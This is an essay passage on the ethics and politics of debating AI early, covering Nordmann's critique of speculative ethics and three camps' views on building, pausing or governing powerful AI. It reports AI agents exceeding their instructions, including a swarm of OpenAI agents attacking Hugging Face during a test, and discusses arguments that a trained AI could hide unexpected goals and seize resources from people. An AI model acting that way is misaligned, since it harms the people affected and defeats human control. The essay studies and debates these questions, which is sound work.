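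Officials tend to ask whether a technology is safe. Wilsdon and Willis found that the public also wants to know why anyone needs it, who will control it, who will benefit, and whether those people deserve trust. Experts cannot answer these questions with a risk assessment. Wilsdon and Willis give the example of a US National Science Foundation report that listed brain-to-brain interaction among the expected benefits of converging technologies. The foundation had a budget of $5.7 billion, and they ask who decided that these were the right goals when more than a billion people lacked safe water.

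They distinguish several motives for holding a public debate. A government may believe that debate is right in a democracy, or expect it to produce better decisions. It may also have what they call an *instrumental* motive, such as winning trust for a technology it already favours. In its science strategy at the time, the British government hoped that early debate would prevent public scepticism from holding technologies back. The organisers of a debate with that purpose will count a public refusal as a failure, so the debate is not open to every verdict.

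The first two motives correspond to separate reasons for paying attention early. The prudential reason is that mistakes are easier to correct early. The democratic reason, which lies behind Marcus's complaint about public consent, is that people should have a say in what affects them. The two are easy to confuse because both support starting soon.

If a panel of experts always chose what was best for the public, the only remaining reason for public debate would be democratic. If instead AI were as easy to undo as a parking rule, everyone could prudently wait and see. People could also have their say later, although anyone who suffered in the meantime might fairly complain that their chance to speak came too late.

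The two reasons also call for different kinds of debate. If the aim is to avoid mistakes, a small, well-informed group may do better than a large, badly informed one. If the aim is fairness, the organisers cannot exclude people for being badly informed, and they have to decide who counts as affected. Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge, who wanted to include the people such decisions usually exclude, never explained how to identify them or how they would gain any influence. This is especially difficult with AI, because a vote in California on a new model gives no say to a translator in Manila.

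### Nordmann's objection

Some philosophers think that debating a technology early can do harm. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued against what he called *speculative ethics*. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and about hopes that it would free people from their physical and mental limits.

Nordmann noticed a recurring kind of sentence that starts with an "if" about a merely possible technology and continues with a "then" about what needs attention now. By the end, the speaker is treating the possibility as a fact. His clearest example concerns immortality. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But this easily turns into the claim that whoever doubts the research today is complicit in murder, which creates a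 duty to support the research, however small its chance of success.

Trend lines can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and according to the draft, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replies that no trend led from operating a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, because nobody knew whether a thought was something one could find in a single brain.

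Nordmann makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming there would be no human-level AI by 2050 meant making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that this shifts the burden of proof, because people who believe in a danger normally have to produce evidence for it, whereas Bostrom expected the doubters to justify their doubt. The objection is slightly unfair, since "could well" claims more than bare possibility, but the passage Nordmann quotes offers no evidence for that stronger claim.

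Nordmann also calls ethical concern a scarce resource that is wasted on incredible futures. While ethicists worried about machines that read minds, surgeons were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremor and depression, with disturbing effects on patients' moods. Nordmann and Rip (2009) call this an opportunity cost in *Mind the gap revisited*. They add that the boldest promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it, because the discussion made their promises more credible. Worries about the most futuristic visions could also make people distrust all the ordinary research called nanotechnology.

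Nordmann's most philosophical complaint is that some questions about the future are unintelligible. Judging whether enhanced human beings would be better off requires a standard. A fixed human nature can't provide one, because human beings have always changed, and present values may mean nothing to the people of the future. Applying our values anyway would be paternalistic, but refusing to apply any would mean giving up on ethics. We also can't say what a better humanity would be like. Nordmann asks whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings might start beating each other up. He thinks people avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate parts to upgrade, so that "strong" becomes "stronger" and "smart" becomes "smarter".

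He directs this at critics as much as at enthusiasts. Someone who writes a long argument against immortality has accepted that it is coming, and so has helped make it believable. Lee Vinsel later made a similar complaint about what he called *criti-hype*.

### What climate forecasts do differently

Nordmann objects to only some statements about the future that begin with "if". He accepts, for example, the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming continues. People who heard it looked to the past and the present to find out whether the trend was real and what might stop it, which is how he thinks people should respond to a forecast. They did not start working out an ethics for life under water.

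The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since planning for higher seas is a sensible part of climate policy and the Dutch do a lot of it. But their plans start from measured sea levels and physical models, and as Bengio concedes, nobody has comparable models for AI. People who forecast AI's effects can still follow much of Nordmann's advice by examining what present systems do, what companies are trying to build, and whether the money and electricity for it exist.

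Nordmann does not object to philosophers using impossible cases to learn about human values, as long as they do not mistake those cases for forecasts. He would also allow people to examine any vision that funders are already paying researchers to pursue. He would have them ask why they should accept a particular promise now, instead of asking what the future will bring.

### The replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should spend their time where it does the most good, which will not always be on current problems or the most likely future ones. A severe enough outcome can merit preparation even when it is very unlikely. Banning speculative cases from ethics would leave scientists without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work.

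Roache is right that we cannot decide what deserves attention by likelihood alone. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 10,000 lives carries the same expected loss of life as 100 certain deaths. But anyone who applies her argument still needs a probability to multiply by, and Nordmann complains that speculative ethicists have no basis for one. If they simply choose a figure, they are open to the same abuse as in Pascal's mugging.

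In 2010, the German philosopher Armin Grunwald proposed examining how well founded a vision is before debating its ethics, by asking which parts of it are known, which are assumed and which are merely hoped for. In a later chapter, *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, he adds that reflecting on speculative visions belongs to an exploratory kind of philosophy, never to applied ethics, and includes studying what the visions mean to the people who hold them. Grunwald's position concedes a good deal to Nordmann, who also wanted to assess visions before debating them, but it keeps the visions under discussion.

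In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) argues that Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to people who try to predict the future. Others describe several futures to show that none is inevitable, or to expose the assumptions behind a popular vision. Urueña wants a wide range of people, not only experts, to debate how plausible and desirable each vision is. This would extend upstream engagement to checking forecasts, which Nordmann and Rip said hardly anyone had an incentive to do.

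Speculation may also be useful even when the forecast fails. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), which draws on environmental ethics and computing, argues that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* supports Nordmann. It accepts that extreme cases may help test general moral principles, but finds unrealistic cases harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can distract from urgent problems.

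### Machine agency, then and now

Nordmann's list of bad "if" sentences includes the claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then we need to change our criminal codes to hold machines responsible. He attributes this proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others.

Developers now run agents that take steps no person chose one by one, but it still does not follow that the agents should be held criminally responsible. Criminal courts usually ask what the accused intended, and they punish people partly to deter them and others. Nobody has shown that a program has intentions of the kind a court looks for, or that punishment would deter it. Present agents do raise the question of whether the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the customer who gave it a task should answer for the damage.

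Whoever offers Nordmann's example treats the technology as certain. They also present one of several possible responses as the only one, a weakness Nordmann did not dwell on. Early debate about machine agency could have been useful if it had compared those responses.

It is less clear that lawmakers needed to start in 2007. Winner recalls that once computers had spread, the law had to extend its idea of property to cover intangible information, and new classes of offence followed. Lawmakers made those changes after the fact, and they can usually rewrite a liability statute too. By Collingridge's reasoning, early effort should go into decisions that are harder to reverse, such as letting a hospital or an army become dependent on agents.

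### Which AI debates still turn an "if" into a "then"

Brey (2012) distinguishes a technology's research stage, when nobody may yet know what devices will come of it, from its development stage, when engineers are designing them. At the research stage, he writes, thinking about future consequences "may be wholly speculative". AI is now at both stages and well beyond them. People use chatbots every day, companies are improving agents, and researchers are still trying to achieve superintelligence and AI that takes over all AI research.

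Nordmann's first charge no longer applies to AI systems already in use, because their "if" has come true. It doesn't apply to some future systems either. Leading companies say openly that they want to build AI more capable than people, and investors fund them to try. By Nordmann's own test, the public may examine that vision now. Bostrom's case has also grown stronger. In 2025, AI systems scored at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it is much bolder now than in 2006 to assume that there will be no human-level AI by 2050.

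Other parts of the debate still fit Nordmann's description closely. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and called deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This argument is almost identical to Nordmann's immortality example. Andreessen assumes that the AI would have worked, that it would have saved more people than it harmed, and that nothing else would have saved them.

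Critics of AI can also treat its arrival as inevitable. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture called "AI could wipe out the working class". Despite the "could" in the title, Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* argues that he starts from a "wholly deterministic" view, in which a few technologists have unleashed AI on the world and no one is in charge of it. People who believe this will prepare to lose their jobs, and may not ask whether their employers have to buy the technology.

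Trend lines need the same care. A steady rise in the length of the tasks that agents can finish is good evidence about agents, and better than the two data points in the workshop minutes. Extending the trend to wages or the fate of governments makes the claim conditional again, because those also depend on managers, voters and courts. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they carefully distinguish those abilities from their effects on society.

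### Scarce concern and strange questions

The objection that speculation takes limited attention away from present problems is strongest when the imagined future and the neglected present are different subjects. That was largely true of nanotechnology, where an ethicist who studied mind-reading implants learned nothing about whether tiny particles were poisonous. With AI the subjects often overlap. A regulator who learns to monitor what a company's AI agents are doing can use that skill on this year's products and on any stronger successors. Whether concern about distant dangers reduces concern about present ones is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

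The overlap has limits. Discussing how to govern a galaxy-wide civilisation does little for someone who was refused a job because of a faulty program. Nordmann and Rip's warning about shadows also applies, since a person who fears superintelligence may come to distrust a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, though that program raises quite different questions. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to discuss particular nanotechnologies rather than nanotechnology as a whole, much as Bender wants people to stop treating AI as one thing.

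Nordmann's third charge, that the questions are unintelligible, is weakest when applied to AI. He made it about people who hope to become a new kind of being, but most questions about AI concern people as they are now. A translator who asks what will become of her work if software does it well can say what she stands to lose without a theory of human perfection. Nor does anyone have to understand the mind of a superintelligence to see that, if it caused human extinction, its victims would lose everything they value. Here Jonas's advice to imagine the loss seems sounder than Nordmann's reluctance.

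The charge does apply to attempts to say whether a world run by superintelligent machines would be *good*. People who try usually take something they like, such as knowledge or pleasure, and imagine much more of it, just as Nordmann's enhancers turned "smart" into "smarter". They have no obvious way of telling whether the inhabitants would or should share their standard.

Nordmann's own question, why anyone should accept a given promise now, is easier to answer and often more useful. A town council that receives an application for a data centre can ask what the company says its AI will do, what evidence it has, who will profit, and what happens to the site and the power lines if the promise fails. The council can ask all this without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

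## Three camps that take AI seriously and disagree about building it

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The two men largely agreed on how much AI matters, but only Coxon had concluded that he should leave.

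People who take transformative AI seriously fall into three camps. Developers such as Amodei think careful companies should build advanced AI, while others want governments to forbid the most powerful kinds. A smaller group thinks both sides focus too much on the AI systems themselves and too little on the hospitals, courts and companies that will use them.

### Why the developers want to build it

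Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed account of what AI might be good for. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

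His answer depends on how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Some tasks are limited by something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei thinks biology is limited mostly by intelligence. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

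The CRISPR example is suggestive, but a late discovery does not prove that a lack of intelligence held biologists back. Amodei himself mentions that scientists often fail to support promising work, and more intelligence would not necessarily persuade a sceptical committee to fund it. Still, if he is even partly right, delay would harm people who could otherwise have been cured. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

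Amodei describes equally large dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser would report. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, or they might obey a terrorist or a dictator. Even peaceful ones could put most people out of work, and such rapid change would have effects that nobody foresaw.

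Amodei does not think disaster is inevitable, or even probable, if such systems are built. Pessimists argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seek power. He calls this a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. In his experience, models do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and later training selects among those motives. He still considers the danger real, because models also develop strange and sometimes destructive behaviour that their makers never intended.

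On this view, the size of the danger depends on how people build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe. Developers can test their safeguards, study what happens inside a model, and hold it back if something looks wrong. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because showing that careful choices reduce a risk is much easier than showing that they reduce it to almost nothing, and Amodei needs to come close to showing the second if everyone's life could be lost.

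### From "someone will build it anyway" to "we should build it"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, though they admitted that almost everyone who had said such a thing about their own work had been wrong. They were also far from sure that the change would turn out well.

Anthropic builds AI even though it considers the technology potentially among the most dangerous in history. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which the company uses to shape the character of its Claude models, describes this as a "calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders than to leave the field to those who care less.

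The reasoning needs more steps than that sentence contains:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful company is among the leaders.
3. The gain in safety outweighs whatever harm the company does by taking part, including any push it gives to the race.
4. The same people and money could not do more good in another way.
5. So the company should build powerful AI.

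The first premise gets most of the attention, but it supports very little on its own. Learning that thieves will rob a house tonight doesn't give a man a reason to rob it himself. Anthropic claims that its participation improves the outcome, and that claim depends on the next three premises.

Amodei defended the first premise in January 2026, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

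The prediction that powerful AI is coming regardless can mean that no single company can prevent it by abstaining, or that no agreement among governments could prevent it. The first is very likely true, and it is all Anthropic needs when deciding what to do alone. To dismiss a ban, Anthropic needs the second, which is much less certain. Every leading company can make the first prediction about the others, and by acting on it they jointly make it come true. If the few firms able to build the most advanced models all stopped at once, none of them could say, for the time being, that powerful AI was coming regardless.

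Amodei's own views have moved on this point. In January the most he could see was a "slight moderation" of the pace, which democracies might gain by denying chips to autocracies. By September Amodei was writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

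Slowing down is far from stopping, and in November Amodei again called a halt "infeasible and undesirable". A proposal also does not show that anyone will carry it out. But within eight months Amodei adopted a policy he had described as untenable. He had also warned that a belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling. The belief that nobody can restrain AI may well be self-fulfilling for the same reason, because people who hold it do not try.

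Amodei supports the second premise with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate turns down other companies because Anthropic has some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell them so. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own success, but the mechanism is believable because good engineers are scarce. A more public example came in September, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the industry, advocated similar steps for other companies, though it is harder to say whether Anthropic's promise caused this.

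Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that such evaluators will check anything. He argues that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to, and that an evaluator who sits at a desk in Anthropic, analyses the same data as its staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He compares this to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. His point about pay is strong, but his broader charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is weaker now that Amodei has outlined legislation that would make evaluators compulsory.

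Amodei himself concedes the difficulty with the third premise, saying that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

Some invented figures show why the size of that effect matters. Suppose that a race without Anthropic carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that an international agreement to go slowly would bring the risk down to 5%, and that the chance of such an agreement is 30%. The overall risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%. Now suppose that Anthropic joins and its example makes the race less dangerous:

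| Risk in the race if Anthropic joins | Overall risk if the chance of agreement stays at 30% | Chance of agreement below which joining does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12.7% | about 5% |
| 19% | 14.8% | 25% |

If Anthropic makes its rivals much safer, joining it is right unless the company nearly destroys the chance of an agreement to limit AI. If it makes them only slightly safer, even a small reduction in that chance cancels the benefit. A successful AI company could plausibly cause such a reduction, because its success makes AI more profitable and gives more people a reason to oppose limits. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic affects its rivals' safety or the chance of an agreement.

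The fourth premise is about what else safety researchers could do. Anthropic argues that they need to study the strongest models, and that commercial success pays for the research and gives the company influence over policy. Amodei adds that studying the models of 2023 to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason for researchers to have access to advanced models, but a weaker reason for building them. If embedded evaluators work as he hopes, they will study the strongest models without training any.

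Commercial interest makes all these judgements harder to trust. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Less than two weeks later, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones.

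Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei points out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is much less than the "extra year or two" that he thinks would greatly reduce the danger. No company is likely to give up that much time alone, so the developers' own argument again raises the question of whether governments can make everyone slow down.

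### Why others want to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that carefulness will not help. Engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by designing each part, and nobody can tell its goals from the resulting numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich sweet food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Training could likewise produce an AI that behaves well while it is weak but pursues something quite unexpected once it has new options.

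Even without hating people, a superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would win any struggle over these resources. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that would make it illegal to have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, and they want governments to be ready to destroy a secret data centre by force.

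Amodei regards this argument as a clean story mistaken for proof, and he has a point about its certainty. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model, examine its inner workings and train it again. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim more certainty than they need to justify a ban. If the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's 10%, and nobody can yet tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one before switching it on, many people would want to wait.

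In October 2025, signatories of a short public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute made a weaker demand. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. These conditions match the two reasons for early debate, which are avoiding mistakes and respecting people's right to a say. People can sign the statement without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone or that nobody will ever learn to control it. The statement is vague about who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, which would become the most important question after a few years of prohibition.

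Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. As Phillips describes their plan, the United States would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until it had a rigorous new safety regime. The government would also pursue international treaties, perhaps like those against nuclear and biological weapons. A permanent ban is odd if research might remove the danger. Its supporters could reply that a legislature can repeal the ban later but could not undo the creation of a superintelligence, and that calling the ban permanent gives companies less reason to prepare for its end. Officials would also need a legal test for superintelligence that they could apply before a system exists. AI already exceeds most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, so its abilities do not all arrive together at one clear threshold.

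The comparison with weapons treaties can support either side. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which is the kind of cheating Amodei fears. But training the most advanced AI is harder to hide than a small germ laboratory, because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Amodei's preferred policy, export controls, already relies on governments being able to keep track of chips. Anyone who trusts them to do that has some reason to think they could also verify a treaty, although a country that made enough of its own chips could evade both.

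Some people who share these fears would still build superintelligence eventually. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would move slowly towards more powerful systems, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year, to give governments time to deal with job losses and the danger of losing control. The proposal falls between Amodei's pacing and a ban. Like a ban, it rests on the assumption that rivals can check up on one another.

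People on both the left and the right worry about AI. The October 2025 signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security. Andrew Day makes a conservative case for concern in *The Left Is Right About AI* (2026), published in *The American Conservative*, where he is a senior editor. He reluctantly admits that he agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist he usually criticizes.

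Day's argument rests on AI's threat to existing infrastructure and does not depend on superintelligence. Power stations, banks and hospitals run on software, or as Klein puts it, "our physical infrastructure is a layer of atoms atop code". AI agents now act inside that software and have already gone beyond their instructions. Day thinks anything that threatens such systems deserves to be taken seriously, whatever one thinks of the people who said so first. He defends Klein's view that AI warrants deep anxiety and government regulation, which is a weaker conclusion than a ban. He reports that his magazine's executive director and several of its regular contributors disagree with him, and he describes a growing consensus on the right that "AI doomerism" is foolish or worse. Some conservatives are in the alarmed camp, but Day does not claim to speak for most of them.

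### Why others put institutions first

Amodei and Yudkowsky agree that the technology is powerful but disagree about nearly everything else. Kapoor and colleagues think this shared belief is mistaken. When they announced their new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in November 2026, they placed the main responses to AI on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take *bottlenecks*, the human, legal and organisational steps that limit how fast a technical ability changes anything.

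People at the top left take the technology seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. If a superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, the only questions left are whether to build it and how fast. People at the bottom right understand the bottlenecks very well and want to keep them. They treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, where they think there are few people.

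Kapoor and colleagues explain the difference with new medicines. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing institutions replies that the slow part is clinical trials, not drug discovery. Trials take years because regulators require them and because untested drugs can hurt people. Kapoor and colleagues agree with this reply but object that the conversation usually ends there. They would also ask whether researchers could do some of the testing on computers, and whether regulators could run trials faster without making them more dangerous. Depending on the answers, the same AI might save many lives or few in the next ten years.

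There is some evidence that even an accurate forecast of what AI will be able to do is a poor guide to how it will affect society. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected of AI in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, judge that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. They add that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, and that few expected so many people to form attachments to chatbots.

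The chart is less fair to Amodei. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed at which cells grow, missing data, physical laws, and people's unwillingness to change their habits. Amodei complains about the bureaucracy of clinical trials and suggests that AI might help improve the system. He rejects the idea of an instant transformation because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects AI to be held up at first and then to find ways around most obstacles, fitting a century of progress into a decade, while Kapoor and colleagues expect human organisations to set the pace for much longer. This difference matters a lot, but it is one of degree, because both sides accept that obstacles such as clinical trials slow progress.

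Yudkowsky and Soares fit better in the top left, and they would probably agree. A superintelligence that wanted to seize power would not seek a regulator's approval. If they are right, better drug trials would not address the danger, and neither would almost any other institution that operates after a company releases a product.

The institutional view also has a weakness, which is that it pays too little attention to harm before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape the effects and need not worry so much about the speed of development. But the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, before any customer had adopted them or any hospital or bank had a chance to refuse them. One incident does not refute a general account of technology, but it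 shows that some of the danger can escape the laboratory before later safeguards apply. Kapoor and colleagues can accommodate this, since they want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, but they would have to care more about what happens before release than the 2025 essay suggests.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also look first to institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they trace the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion. They regard a language model as a *social technology*, a systematic way of reorganising relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies are. A chatbot's advice indirectly connects the person asking with the vast number of unnamed people whose writing it draws on, even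 though the exchange seems to involve only a machine.

On this view, the Singularity, the great break in history, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is another stage of it. Farrell and Shalizi think stories about all-powerful machines are "not nearly weird enough", because they leave out the messy ways complicated technologies and societies collide. They write only that AI *may* turn out to be very important, so they accept the weaker form of the importance claim. Their approach is most useful for questions such as what happens to an office when a program writes all of its reports. It is less convincing where they treat it as a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. Unlike a library, OpenAI's agents acted in ways that people had to defend themselves against, whether or not the agents had motives in any deep sense.

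In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a writer who publishes as oliviahelens gives a more general reply. She accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about slow adoption, and thinks they are closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But in her view, slow adoption is evidence mostly about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting, and a change that takes fifty years can still be unlike any before it. She argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, whereas AI can do the thinking itself.

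Her best example is chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he championed teams of one person and one machine, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest machine alone. In her account, the human partner was useless by about 2013. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make the same mistake when they say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They had anticipated the example and answered that chess rewards speed, while in many other areas people are already close to the best possible performance. oliviahelens points to predicting protein shapes, where human methods had stalled at around 40% accuracy and a program reached about 90%.

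She is right that people can be very far from the limit without knowing it, as the protein example shows, but this does not settle the whole argument. Predicting a protein's shape is still a task whose answer others can check, and it does not require a patient's consent or a legislature's vote. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, so they also accept her point that slow change can be profound. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will stay a tool that people control.

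### What actually divides them

The camps' disagreement is weak evidence for the logical reading of the independence claim, since one side may be reasoning badly. It is stronger evidence that each camp's verdict follows from the importance of AI together with some further beliefs, and that each of these sets of beliefs is consistent. Amodei and Yudkowsky are the clearest comparison because they expect machines of roughly similar power. Kapoor and colleagues may expect a smaller change, so part of their disagreement with the other two may be about how important AI is.

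The easiest way to see the further beliefs is to change them one at a time. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That belief would move him most of the way to supporting a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. A proven way to control it would remove their main argument, though not necessarily the public's right to refuse it.

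The next belief is about whether rivals can be held to an agreement. If American and Chinese inspectors could reliably detect every large training run, Amodei would have much less reason to fear that autocracies would carry on while democracies waited, and he would have to defend building quickly on the benefits alone. If no treaty could ever bind China, a supporter of a ban would have to choose between stopping alone and joining a race that they expect to end in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to join, because they think a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Someone who thought the danger was only moderate might reluctantly compete.

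The speed of AI progress matters most to the people who put institutions first, because reforming drug trials or teaching courts to handle AI takes years. If AI needs decades to change society, there is time for these reforms, and working on institutions is probably the best use of anyone's effort. If AI can improve itself so quickly that the decisive changes come within a year or two, most of the reforms will come too late. People who care about institutions would then have a reason to want development slowed, to give institutions time to adapt.

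People also weigh the same outcomes differently, and better evidence about AI would not settle those differences. Someone with an incurable illness loses more from a ten-year delay than a healthy person does, and may accept a risk for themselves that they have no right to impose on everyone else.

Even so, talking about AI's importance may not be neutral in practice. Anthropic's founders said they started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution. They also had serious doubts about whether it would go well, yet they added another company at the frontier. The same belief in AI's importance led Coxon to resign from Anthropic.

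People can use AI's high stakes to argue for haste as easily as for caution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone must stop because a mistake would be fatal. oliviahelens argues that because AI is not a normal technology, the West must keep control of its direction and must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Both arguments grow stronger as the technology seems more powerful. Karnofsky hesitated to spread the bare message that AI is important because he worried about this kind of haste. People who want to draw attention to AI without pushing listeners towards a verdict would therefore also have to discuss safety, rivals and speed, and admit how uncertain each of them is.

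## The charge that serious talk about AI is advertising for it

Some critics think that talk of AI's importance does harm even if it leads nobody to rush to build AI. They argue that anyone who describes AI as powerful enough to remake or end the world is giving its makers free advertising, because the makers tell investors the same thing.

Coxon's resignation made this quarrel public, and the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* published both sides on consecutive days. The British writer Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) agreed in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories impress investors. Serazio (2026) argued more mildly in *AI might “kill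 us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can also serve as an advertisement. If they are right, the practical reading of the independence claim is false, because nobody could draw attention to AI's importance without helping the companies that sell it.

### Social media and the mind-control ray

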